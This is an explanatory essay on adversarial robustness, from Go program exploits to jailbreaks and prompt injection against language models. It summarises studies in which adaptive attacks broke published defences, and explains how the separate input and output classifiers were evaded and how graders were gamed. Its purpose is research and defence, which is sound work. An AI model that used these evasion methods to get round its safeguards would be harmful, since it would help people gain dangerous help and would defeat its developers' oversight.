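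The vision transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause. The remaining suspected cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. The successful ring attacks look to humans like minor variations on one idea, so the programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. According to KataGo's developer, this rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and the same shape is usually harmless. When he changed the rule, the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same. Because the mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, search corrects it more easily than the ring problem.

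Tseng and colleagues suggested training an agent against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in another two-player game. Two population methods produced agents that were harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but each finished agent still lost more than half its games to an adversary trained against it.

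In the newest Go result, from July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in ordinary play, according to a South Korean newspaper report (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to a Chinese newspaper report (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the game that the Chinese report describes, he chose an opening that left little of the board to fight over and protected his lead. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. The versions and time limits differed, but the gap suggests that knowing a program's blind spot can help much more than being the best player in the world.

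The Go results show that performance far above human level is not enough to make a system robust. They can't show whether more general systems would have the same weakness, because KataGo only plays Go, and a more general system might detect that something odd was happening.

### Larger language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone makes language models more robust. They used two families of models, one ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and the other from 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of these models into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review is positive, because a classifier's errors are easy to count. The attacks added a short string of text to the end of an input. One chose the string at random, one used the model's gradients, and one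 searched without gradients. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer.

Among models with no safety training, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size. When the task was to say which of two words is longer, size made no difference.

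Howe and colleagues also tested chat models from the second family on harmful requests that the models normally refuse. Each larger model was more robust than the next smaller one. The researchers think this is because the chat models had been through safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

Their adversarial training supports this explanation. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting inputs to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computing that they used more in total.

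Protection carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against the gradient attack also resisted the weaker search attack. When the attacker moved the adversarial string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept much less. When the string was at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. Larger models therefore generalised a little further from the attacks they had trained on, but they did not become robust to attacks in general.

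### More reasoning at run time

Language models called *reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before answering, which is roughly comparable to KataGo's search. A developer can let such a model use more steps, and therefore more computation, without retraining it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust.

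In the simplest experiment by Zaremba and colleagues, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In one attack, the passage contained many worked examples with the wrong answers. In another, a second language model had up to 25 tries and learned from each failure. For an attack of any given strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model had to read. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

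They also asked forty people to write jailbreaks against o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. Afterwards they tried each successful prompt at the other four levels:

| Level of reasoning | Success rate of prompts written for other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
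| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts to break as the lowest. How much that helps depends on how persistent the attacker is. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get through 61% of the time at the lowest level and 36% at the highest. An attacker who made a hundred would get through about 99% of the time even at the highest level. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures, and this probably makes persistence even more effective. A defence can therefore halve the number of successful attacks by casual users but do little to stop a determined attacker.

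More reasoning did not always help. When the rule was vague, as with requests for information that has both harmless and harmful uses, the automated attacker needed only a few tries at every level of reasoning to reword a request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the policies and the grading rather than to a lack of robustness. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix loopholes in the law.

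Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. One kind of prompt got o1-mini to reason less, which made it more vulnerable, though the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. So more reasoning helps on average, but a long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer in a particular case. An attacker who could change the model's internals without limit could also succeed nearly every time.

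*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) followed up this work with open models that process both images and text. Extra reasoning greatly improved robustness in models that were already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training, and helped the others less. The proposed explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble something in the training data. If that is right, run-time reasoning can supplement dedicated robustness training but can't replace it.

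### Commercial models in 2026

If robustness came automatically with capability, the leading models of any given month should be about equally hard to break. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four of them and found nothing of the kind. It counted a jailbreak as *universal* if one method got harmful help with more than three quarters of the requests in at least one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report how many universal jailbreaks turned up among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and among 500 combinations chosen by experts. The estimated cost is what an attacker using random search would spend to find one:

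| Model | Random search (of 1,000) | Expert guidance (of 500) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Newer models were not always harder to break than their predecessors. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better, and sometimes worse, in the other four areas. They found no universal jailbreaks in either the previous or the newer Claude and GPT models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), credits the strong results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. These include filters outside the model, so the scores measure the robustness of whole products and are weaker evidence of how robust the underlying networks are.

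Finding no working combinations in a random search is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so the result is compatible with up to about 300,000 working ones. The experts' failure makes a number that high less likely. But Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses and have broken many image defences. FAR.AI says its results do not certify any model as secure.

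Two other tests had similar results. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* gave Grok 4.5 the highest capability score of any xAI model on its leaderboard but the lowest security score of any model, 45.2. Grok 4.3 scored 70.3 on security. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, came within 0.6 points of Claude Fable 5 on security. F5 sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but its ranking of the two Grok models broadly agrees with FAR.AI's. In both tests, a model's security seems to depend more on which company made it than on how capable it is.

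XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* shows how far a model's average and worst-case results can differ. Most of the language models it covers did well on standard tests of refusing harmful requests, but under jailbreak attacks the highest worst-case safety score was only 82%, achieved by GPT-5.2.

### Do attackers or defenders gain faster?

Both sides can buy progress with computing power, so the rates matter. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, $A$, as the defender spends more on adversarial training, $D$. For a model of fixed size, the relationship was roughly

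$$A = c\,D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

With an exponent of 1, both sides could double their resources and the success rate would stay the same. With an exponent below 1, the attacker would gain from this. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times the resources would only force the attacker to use twice as many. The exponent was below 1 for every model size studied, and the defender did even worse against a type of attack not used in training.

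The constant $c$ tended to be higher for larger models, which favours the defender. If that continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it. This is the best quantitative support for the hope that scale will help, but the defender's advantage depends on developers continuing adversarial training as their models grow. The projection is also an extrapolation from fairly small classifiers and one kind of defence. Attackers may also be willing to devote more resources to larger models, which are more tempting targets.

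In Go, the comparison depends on which compute is counted. The last adversary used 26% of the compute that had gone into the program it attacked, but most of that program's compute had gone into learning to play Go. Within the nine rounds of adversarial training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to stop them. A developer who relies on adversarial training has to keep repeating that search, while an attacker can stop at the first success.

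## What changed when language models became the target?

A user who wants prohibited help from a chatbot also needs only one success, and has much more freedom than someone who alters photographs. This is a jailbreak, in which the user works against the developer. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user through a web page or an email.

Jailbreakers usually want information that could harm the public. Prompt injections usually harm particular people, for instance by leaking their private data, deleting their files or sending emails in their name. It is much easier to say who would attack a language model than who would make invisible changes to images, since some people want help with weapons and others want to read a stranger's email.

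### Why nothing limits the input

Whether an image classifier's answer is wrong depends on what the picture shows, so the rules for attacks have to stop the attacker from changing that. The ℓp limit did this crudely, by restricting how much the attacker could alter the pixels. In the opinion paper *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that jailbreaks have no such limit. Instructions for making a nerve agent are forbidden whatever the user typed, so the rules have no reason to keep the attacker close to any particular input.

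In symbols, a chatbot that nobody can jailbreak needs

$$f(x)\notin H \quad \text{for every text } x$$

where $H$ is the set of forbidden replies. A robust image classifier only has to be right in a small region around each picture, but the chatbot has to behave on every text that anyone could write. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{100}$ possible messages of only 20 fragments.

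Researchers still have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues note that a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has learned nothing and exposed no real weakness.

In prompt injection, by contrast, the action the attacker wants is often legitimate in itself. An assistant should send an email if its user asks for one, but not in response to instructions on a web page. A defence therefore has to keep track of whose instructions the model is following. The input has no natural limit here either, since attackers can write whatever they like on the page.

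Some attackers can also change the model. This would be pointless to study with an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain one can obviously make it inaccurate. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model doesn't mind if retraining damages its other abilities, as long as the model can still provide the information.

Jailbreakers are constrained by the need for a usable reply, because many jailbreaks make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, measured this effect on a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but it answered only 49% and 32.3% correctly under two attacks that disguise the request and the reply. The researchers worried about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find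 other disguises that weaken the model less.

### Thousands of tries

Suppose a filter stops 999 out of every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000}\Big)^{5{,}000}\approx 99.3\%$$

For 5,000 attempts to have only a 1% chance of getting even one prompt through, the filter could fail only about once in 500,000 attempts. Those 5,000 attempts could come from one person or from a thousand people trying five times each, and anyone who succeeds can post the prompt online.

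The same kind of arithmetic can favour the defender when an attacker needs many successes instead of one. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need help with most of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier Anthropic paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a simple model of this. They gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one, based on the best result anyone had achieved against their filters. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at ten steps in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

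The steps stop being independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which in effect turns the product into a model with no safeguards. Amateurs also can't check whether the answers are correct, so they need a method that works reliably. For these reasons, Anthropic focuses on preventing universal jailbreaks and accepts that some individual answers will leak.

### Twelve defences, none of which held

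By 2025, researchers had published many defences against both kinds of attack, often reporting attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of these defences. The team of fourteen included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two members, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already broken many image defences.

The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. None of the twelve held:

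| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds text that reminds the model of its task or its rules | Over 95% |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | Secretly tests whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for one; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for the other |

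One of the trained models had let through only 2% of the attacks on a standard list, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Secrecy, which Kerckhoffs advised against relying on, did help one of the hidden checks a little. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the design and 95% when they knew it.

The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people together beat every defence they faced. In one set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. In the image work, by contrast, short programs had found better attacks than any person could. A developer can't rely on a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack to test a language model, because the strongest known attacker is a large group of inventive people.

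Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, so the fact that they broke all twelve isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. They also tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, which may matter a great deal to a company. They acknowledge this for filters, which are cheap to add and stop unsophisticated attackers, and call them a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

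### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues think we should expect results like these. After a decade, researchers still haven't solved the toy problem of small changes to images, and the new problems are harder in three ways. Two of the paper's four authors, including Carlini, work at Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from people with a stake in the defences. The paper gives six case studies, three of which illustrate the argument well.

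*Unlearning*, which means removing something a model has learned, shows how the problems have become harder to define. It used to mean removing the influence of one training example, so that nobody could tell the resulting model from one that had never seen the example. That goal is precise, and researchers have exact solutions for small models. With language models, developers want to remove a whole subject, such as everything useful for making biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can define exactly where that subject ends. Success is also hard to confirm, because a model that no longer produces a fact on request may still contain it.

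Prompt injection illustrates why the problems are harder to solve for language models. Adversarial training on images relies on gradients to find nearly worst-case changes. Text is made of discrete words, so gradients are a much poorer guide. Developers therefore train mostly on known attacks, and the second row of the table shows the results. Certified defences don't help either, because nobody has a sensible limit on changes to the text for them to certify.

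Jailbreaks are harder to evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the replies. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Attackers can also fool judges, and a defence can score too well if it resembles the judge. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful replies and the judge recognises 80 of them. A filter built in the same way might block exactly those 80. The measured success rate would then be zero, although 20 harmful replies got through. Human judges aren't a perfect substitute, because non-experts can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

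Companies change their commercial products without notice, so a researcher who tries to repeat last month's experiment may be testing a different system.

### Four replies

Rando and colleagues present four opposing views and answer most of them. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally stopped working on toy problems. Researchers could have invented a toy problem for language models too, say by letting the attacker add only a short prefix, but most preferred to study attackers as they are. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for something close to this in 2018. Rando and colleagues don't really dispute this view, but they think the field has lost its ability to measure progress by moving to more realistic problems.

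Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. A chatbot could refuse to explain how to make explosives in any context, whereas a classifier that must never call a cat guacamole still has to recognise guacamole. But the same knowledge can be expressed in countless ways, and a user can split a dangerous question into parts that each look innocent. Some researchers hope to recognise forbidden topics from patterns inside the network, wherever they come up. Similar detectors for adversarial images looked promising until attackers designed attacks to evade them, and Rando and colleagues cite early evidence that the new detectors have the same problem.

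The third view is that several imperfect safeguards may be enough together. Rando and colleagues accept that layered safeguards have protected users, but they are concerned that outsiders can't properly examine a complicated, secret system and that companies may mistake obscurity for security.

Some people point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that the average case has improved but the worst case barely has. FAR.AI's results for Claude and GPT suggest somewhat more progress than that, but its test left out adaptive attacks, the kind that broke all twelve published defences.

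They advise researchers to say which of two purposes a paper serves. If it is about real security, showing that an attack causes obvious harm is useful even when nobody can measure the harm exactly. If it is meant to advance understanding, it should tackle a narrow, formally defined problem.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same diagnosis and spent more time on solutions. They think tests of language models confuse what a model is supposed to refuse with whether an attacker can make it stop refusing. Some tests, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. If a developer never trained a model to avoid this, the model will do it without any attack, but its robustness score will still drop.

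They suggest testing each kind of harm separately, so that copyright, bias and toxic language aren't combined into one score. They want academics to spend less time breaking the newest commercial product and more on models anyone can download. They also want public leaderboards with agreed settings. They still see a need for broad assessments, but don't think every paper has to attempt one.

They also point out that researchers have lost one of the warning signs they used when testing image defences. If an attack with no size limit failed, that showed something was wrong with the experiment. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so a failure no longer shows this.

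An obvious worry about this proposal is that the ℓp problem was already simple, reproducible and measurable, yet years of work on it did little to improve anyone's security. Schwinn and colleagues blame the slow progress on careless evaluation and the pursuit of high scores, not on the choice of a simple problem. That explains the broken defences fairly well, but it doesn't address Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that no real attacker had to obey the ℓp limit. Testing one real harm at a time would avoid that complaint, because the narrow problem would then be part of the real one.

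### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has tried the layered approach on one narrow group of harms, the use of its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 starts from a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. The rules allow the model to explain high-school chemistry, for instance, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes many examples of both kinds. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, disguise them with known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. To deal with a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

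An attack has to get past the model's own refusals and both classifiers. Sharma and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. The comparison therefore works less well against adaptive attackers, who can search for an input that fools every filter at once. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still got through several stacked filters.

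To test the classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten questions about such weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours (range about 3,200 to 7,400) and sending in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unfiltered model would give.

The filters that produced that result in the contest also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could sell a product that used them. The researchers then built a more practical version. In an automated test about chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. But the people in the contest never attacked this version, so the contest result doesn't show how well it resists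 human attackers.

The contest also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. A programming mistake let through up to 128 more word fragments after the filter had flagged a reply to be stopped. The most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading, with long replies that matched many items on the graders' checklist but were much less useful than their scores suggested. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which in this case was the evaluation.

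### Cheaper filters, and how much stronger they are

Later tests did find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 filters and had people send them 695,000 queries. The testers found 13 serious attacks, defined as those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the attacks worked on all eight, and finding each took about 27 hours on average. The main flaw was that one classifier saw only the request and the other only the reply, so an attacker could make each look harmless by itself.

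The fix was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request. It worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the researchers added a cheap first stage that screens everything and passes on only what seems suspicious. This stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. A language model computes many internal numbers as it writes, and the probe scores them in the way the cat-and-dog classifier scores pixels. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system decides using both scores. The two make different mistakes more often than a pair of ordinary classifiers does, so combining them catches more attacks.

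| System | Computing cost compared with the 2025 filters | Serious weaknesses found | Queries by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 filters, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. Even at the old filters' rate, which would average 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. That calculation treats the queries as independent, which they aren't. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way and the filters protected different models.

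Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts later found one with a lot of effort and some automated tools. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. Because the earlier system was broken after a similar test had found no universal jailbreak, this result shows at most that breaking the final system takes skilled people a long time. That would stop most casual users, but perhaps not a well-funded group.

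The work doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues, who did not include these classifiers among their twelve and were not measuring effort. It follows the advice of Schwinn and colleagues by testing a single kind of harm with fixed questions and comparing the answers with those of an unfiltered model. But it goes against their advice in that outsiders can't repeat the experiments, because the models are private and Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the method for security reasons.

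This approach would also be hard to apply to prompt injection. A filter can learn to recognize a nerve agent recipe in almost any conversation, but an email sent because of an injected instruction can look ordinary. To catch it, the filter would have to determine whether the user or an attacker wanted it sent.

### Filters that hold up a release

Anthropic developed the classifiers as part of its commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require"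 (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

The pause in releases, which depends on the filters, is separate from a training delay that he announced in the same essay. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That delay is provisionally set to end in January.

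FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 only four months earlier, so it may seem odd that Anthropic's filters were the ones holding up a release. But how good a filter has to be depends on what it protects. If attackers make $N$ attempts, the filter fails on a share $q$ of them and each failure does harm $h$, the expected harm is

$$N \times q \times h$$

If a new model could do ten times as much damage when misused, the filter would have to fail a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. A filter that is good enough for one model can therefore be too weak for the next, even if nobody has found a new way to attack it.

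Anthropic has put staff as well as time into the problem. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. None of the image defences on RobustBench had as much commercial importance, whether or not preventing misuse counts as safety research.

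For now the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Amodei would like the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that whether anyone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He proposes, among other things, blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match.

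A regulator who enforced such a rule would need to measure how robust a filter is, which Rando and colleagues say researchers do badly. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees, and CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. They could attack the filters with full knowledge of the design, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but the public would still have to trust their results.

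## Does work on small perturbations make advanced AI safer?

Open Philanthropy funded research on image robustness because it expected the work to make advanced AI safer. Any benefit would have to be indirect, since an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe just because someone changed each pixel of a photograph by 3%. Supporters have given five main reasons to expect an indirect benefit.

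### A condition that every safe system must meet

A system that withstands every attack must also withstand small perturbations, so researchers will have to solve that smaller problem at some point and may as well start with it. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini gave a reason to study attackers even where none exist: if someone trying to make a system fail can't do it, the system won't fail by chance either.

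Robustness to attack implies robustness to accidental changes only for the inputs that the attacker was free to search. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel will also withstand accidental changes within that limit, but fog alters a photograph much more.

For random noise, the connection between accidents and attacks is exact. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied a theorem about the bell curve. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in an image, and suppose that a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, where $\mu$ is below one half. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of

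$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

from an input that the network gets wrong. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the network errs on 1% of the copies, this distance is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image the noise itself typically moves the picture by about 5.5, or 24 times as far. The networks in the study came close to this limit, so their adversarial examples were about as near as their ordinary errors in noise would lead one to expect.

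A network therefore can't withstand small worst-case changes to noisy images unless it almost never errs in much larger random noise. This supports the claim that the two kinds of robustness are linked. But it also means researchers could instead approach the problem by reducing errors in random noise, which are much easier to measure.

Advanced AI may be safe without complete robustness, even if complete robustness requires robustness to small perturbations. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that an aligned system that attackers can exploit isn't necessarily dangerous, especially if it can repair itself. It describes exploitable helper systems, such as reward models, as a greater concern. The outputs that fool a reward model need not resemble any earlier output.

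### A clean problem for testing methods

Small perturbations are a convenient test problem because a computer can score the results. Carlini explained that the attacks are also simple in principle. Anyone who can train a network with gradients can also use them to attack it, whereas no comparable method finds the bugs in an ordinary compiled program. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked.

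Researchers still often tested defences incorrectly. Carlini showed his audience a defence from a leading security conference. The classifier labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When its inventors attacked it, accuracy on a sample rose to 100%, though it should have fallen. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Developers can also satisfy a clean measure in a way that defeats its purpose. The handwritten-digit classifier that nobody could break within the 0.3 limit seems to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes. When Ford and colleagues tested it on digits covered with random specks, it labelled 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary classifier. With random noise on every pixel, the scores were 78.2% and 96.9%. The robust classifier did better on only one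 of the four kinds of damage they tried, a random warping of the image.

Other well-defined problems may be closer to alignment. One writer who considered adversarial examples overrated proposed a contest in which a program receives noisy samples of an unknown function, which stand in for imperfect data about what people want. The program must either pick a permitted input with a high value or abstain and score zero. Most inputs have negative values, and the permitted ones may lie far from the samples. Ordinary adversarial examples are a special case in which an adversary who has studied the program chooses the only two permitted inputs. The contest would directly measure whether a program can optimise an imperfect objective without doing harm.

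### Bugs or features?

The third argument is that adversarial examples reveal what networks have learned. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these examples come from patterns in the data that people can't see but that do help to identify the object. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as bugs that better training would remove.

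In their definition, a *feature* is any number $f(x)$ that a network could compute from an image. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is also robust if it still agrees, on average, after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

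Suppose a feature's agreement with the label averages 0.3, but a small change to an image can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2. The feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the network will rely on the feature anyway.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture slightly until a network put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats.

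On CIFAR-10, the network got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every dog was labelled as a cat, every cat as some other fixed class, and so on. The features a person can see in those pictures consistently point to the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7%. In a separate experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network.

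The explanation also accounts for adversarial examples that fool several networks, since networks trained on similar data learn similar invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the "mislabelled" pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for another network.

They conceded that some adversarial examples could still be bugs. Preetum Nakkiran had built some that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of parameters, and argues for treating them separately from adversarial examples that exploit useful features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that many of the invisible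 patterns are entangled with visible, meaningful ones and so are less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

The dispute matters for alignment because the two explanations suggest different remedies. Better training might remove bugs, but it would tend to keep features that improve accuracy. To remove those, someone would have to specify which features people care about, which resembles the general problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers meant and not just what they measured.

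However, researchers could have reached much of this conclusion without attacks. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered ImageNet photographs until only very fine detail remained, so faint that people could hardly see it. Networks trained and tested on these images still classified about half of them correctly.

Experiments on human perception gave some researchers more hope. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, said that one of his two main disagreements with Christiano was over how hard it is to make machine learning robust. In later work relevant to this question, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo adversarially trained image classifiers and then searched for image changes that altered the classifiers' answers. The changes measured up to 30 in the ℓ2 norm, while two ImageNet pictures typically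 differ by about 130. The changes also altered what people saw when the pictures appeared for less than a second, whereas random changes of the same size did not. One essayist took this as a sign that adversarial training can smooth a network's oddly shaped categories until they resemble human ones.

Adversarial training would be hard to extend beyond images, however. It needs a limit on the attacker's changes and a correct label for every changed input. For images, a small limit meets both needs because a slightly changed image keeps its original label. There is no such limit for an AI system that judges plans of action. One reader of the essay gave the example of a business plan, whose success may depend on a tiny detail.

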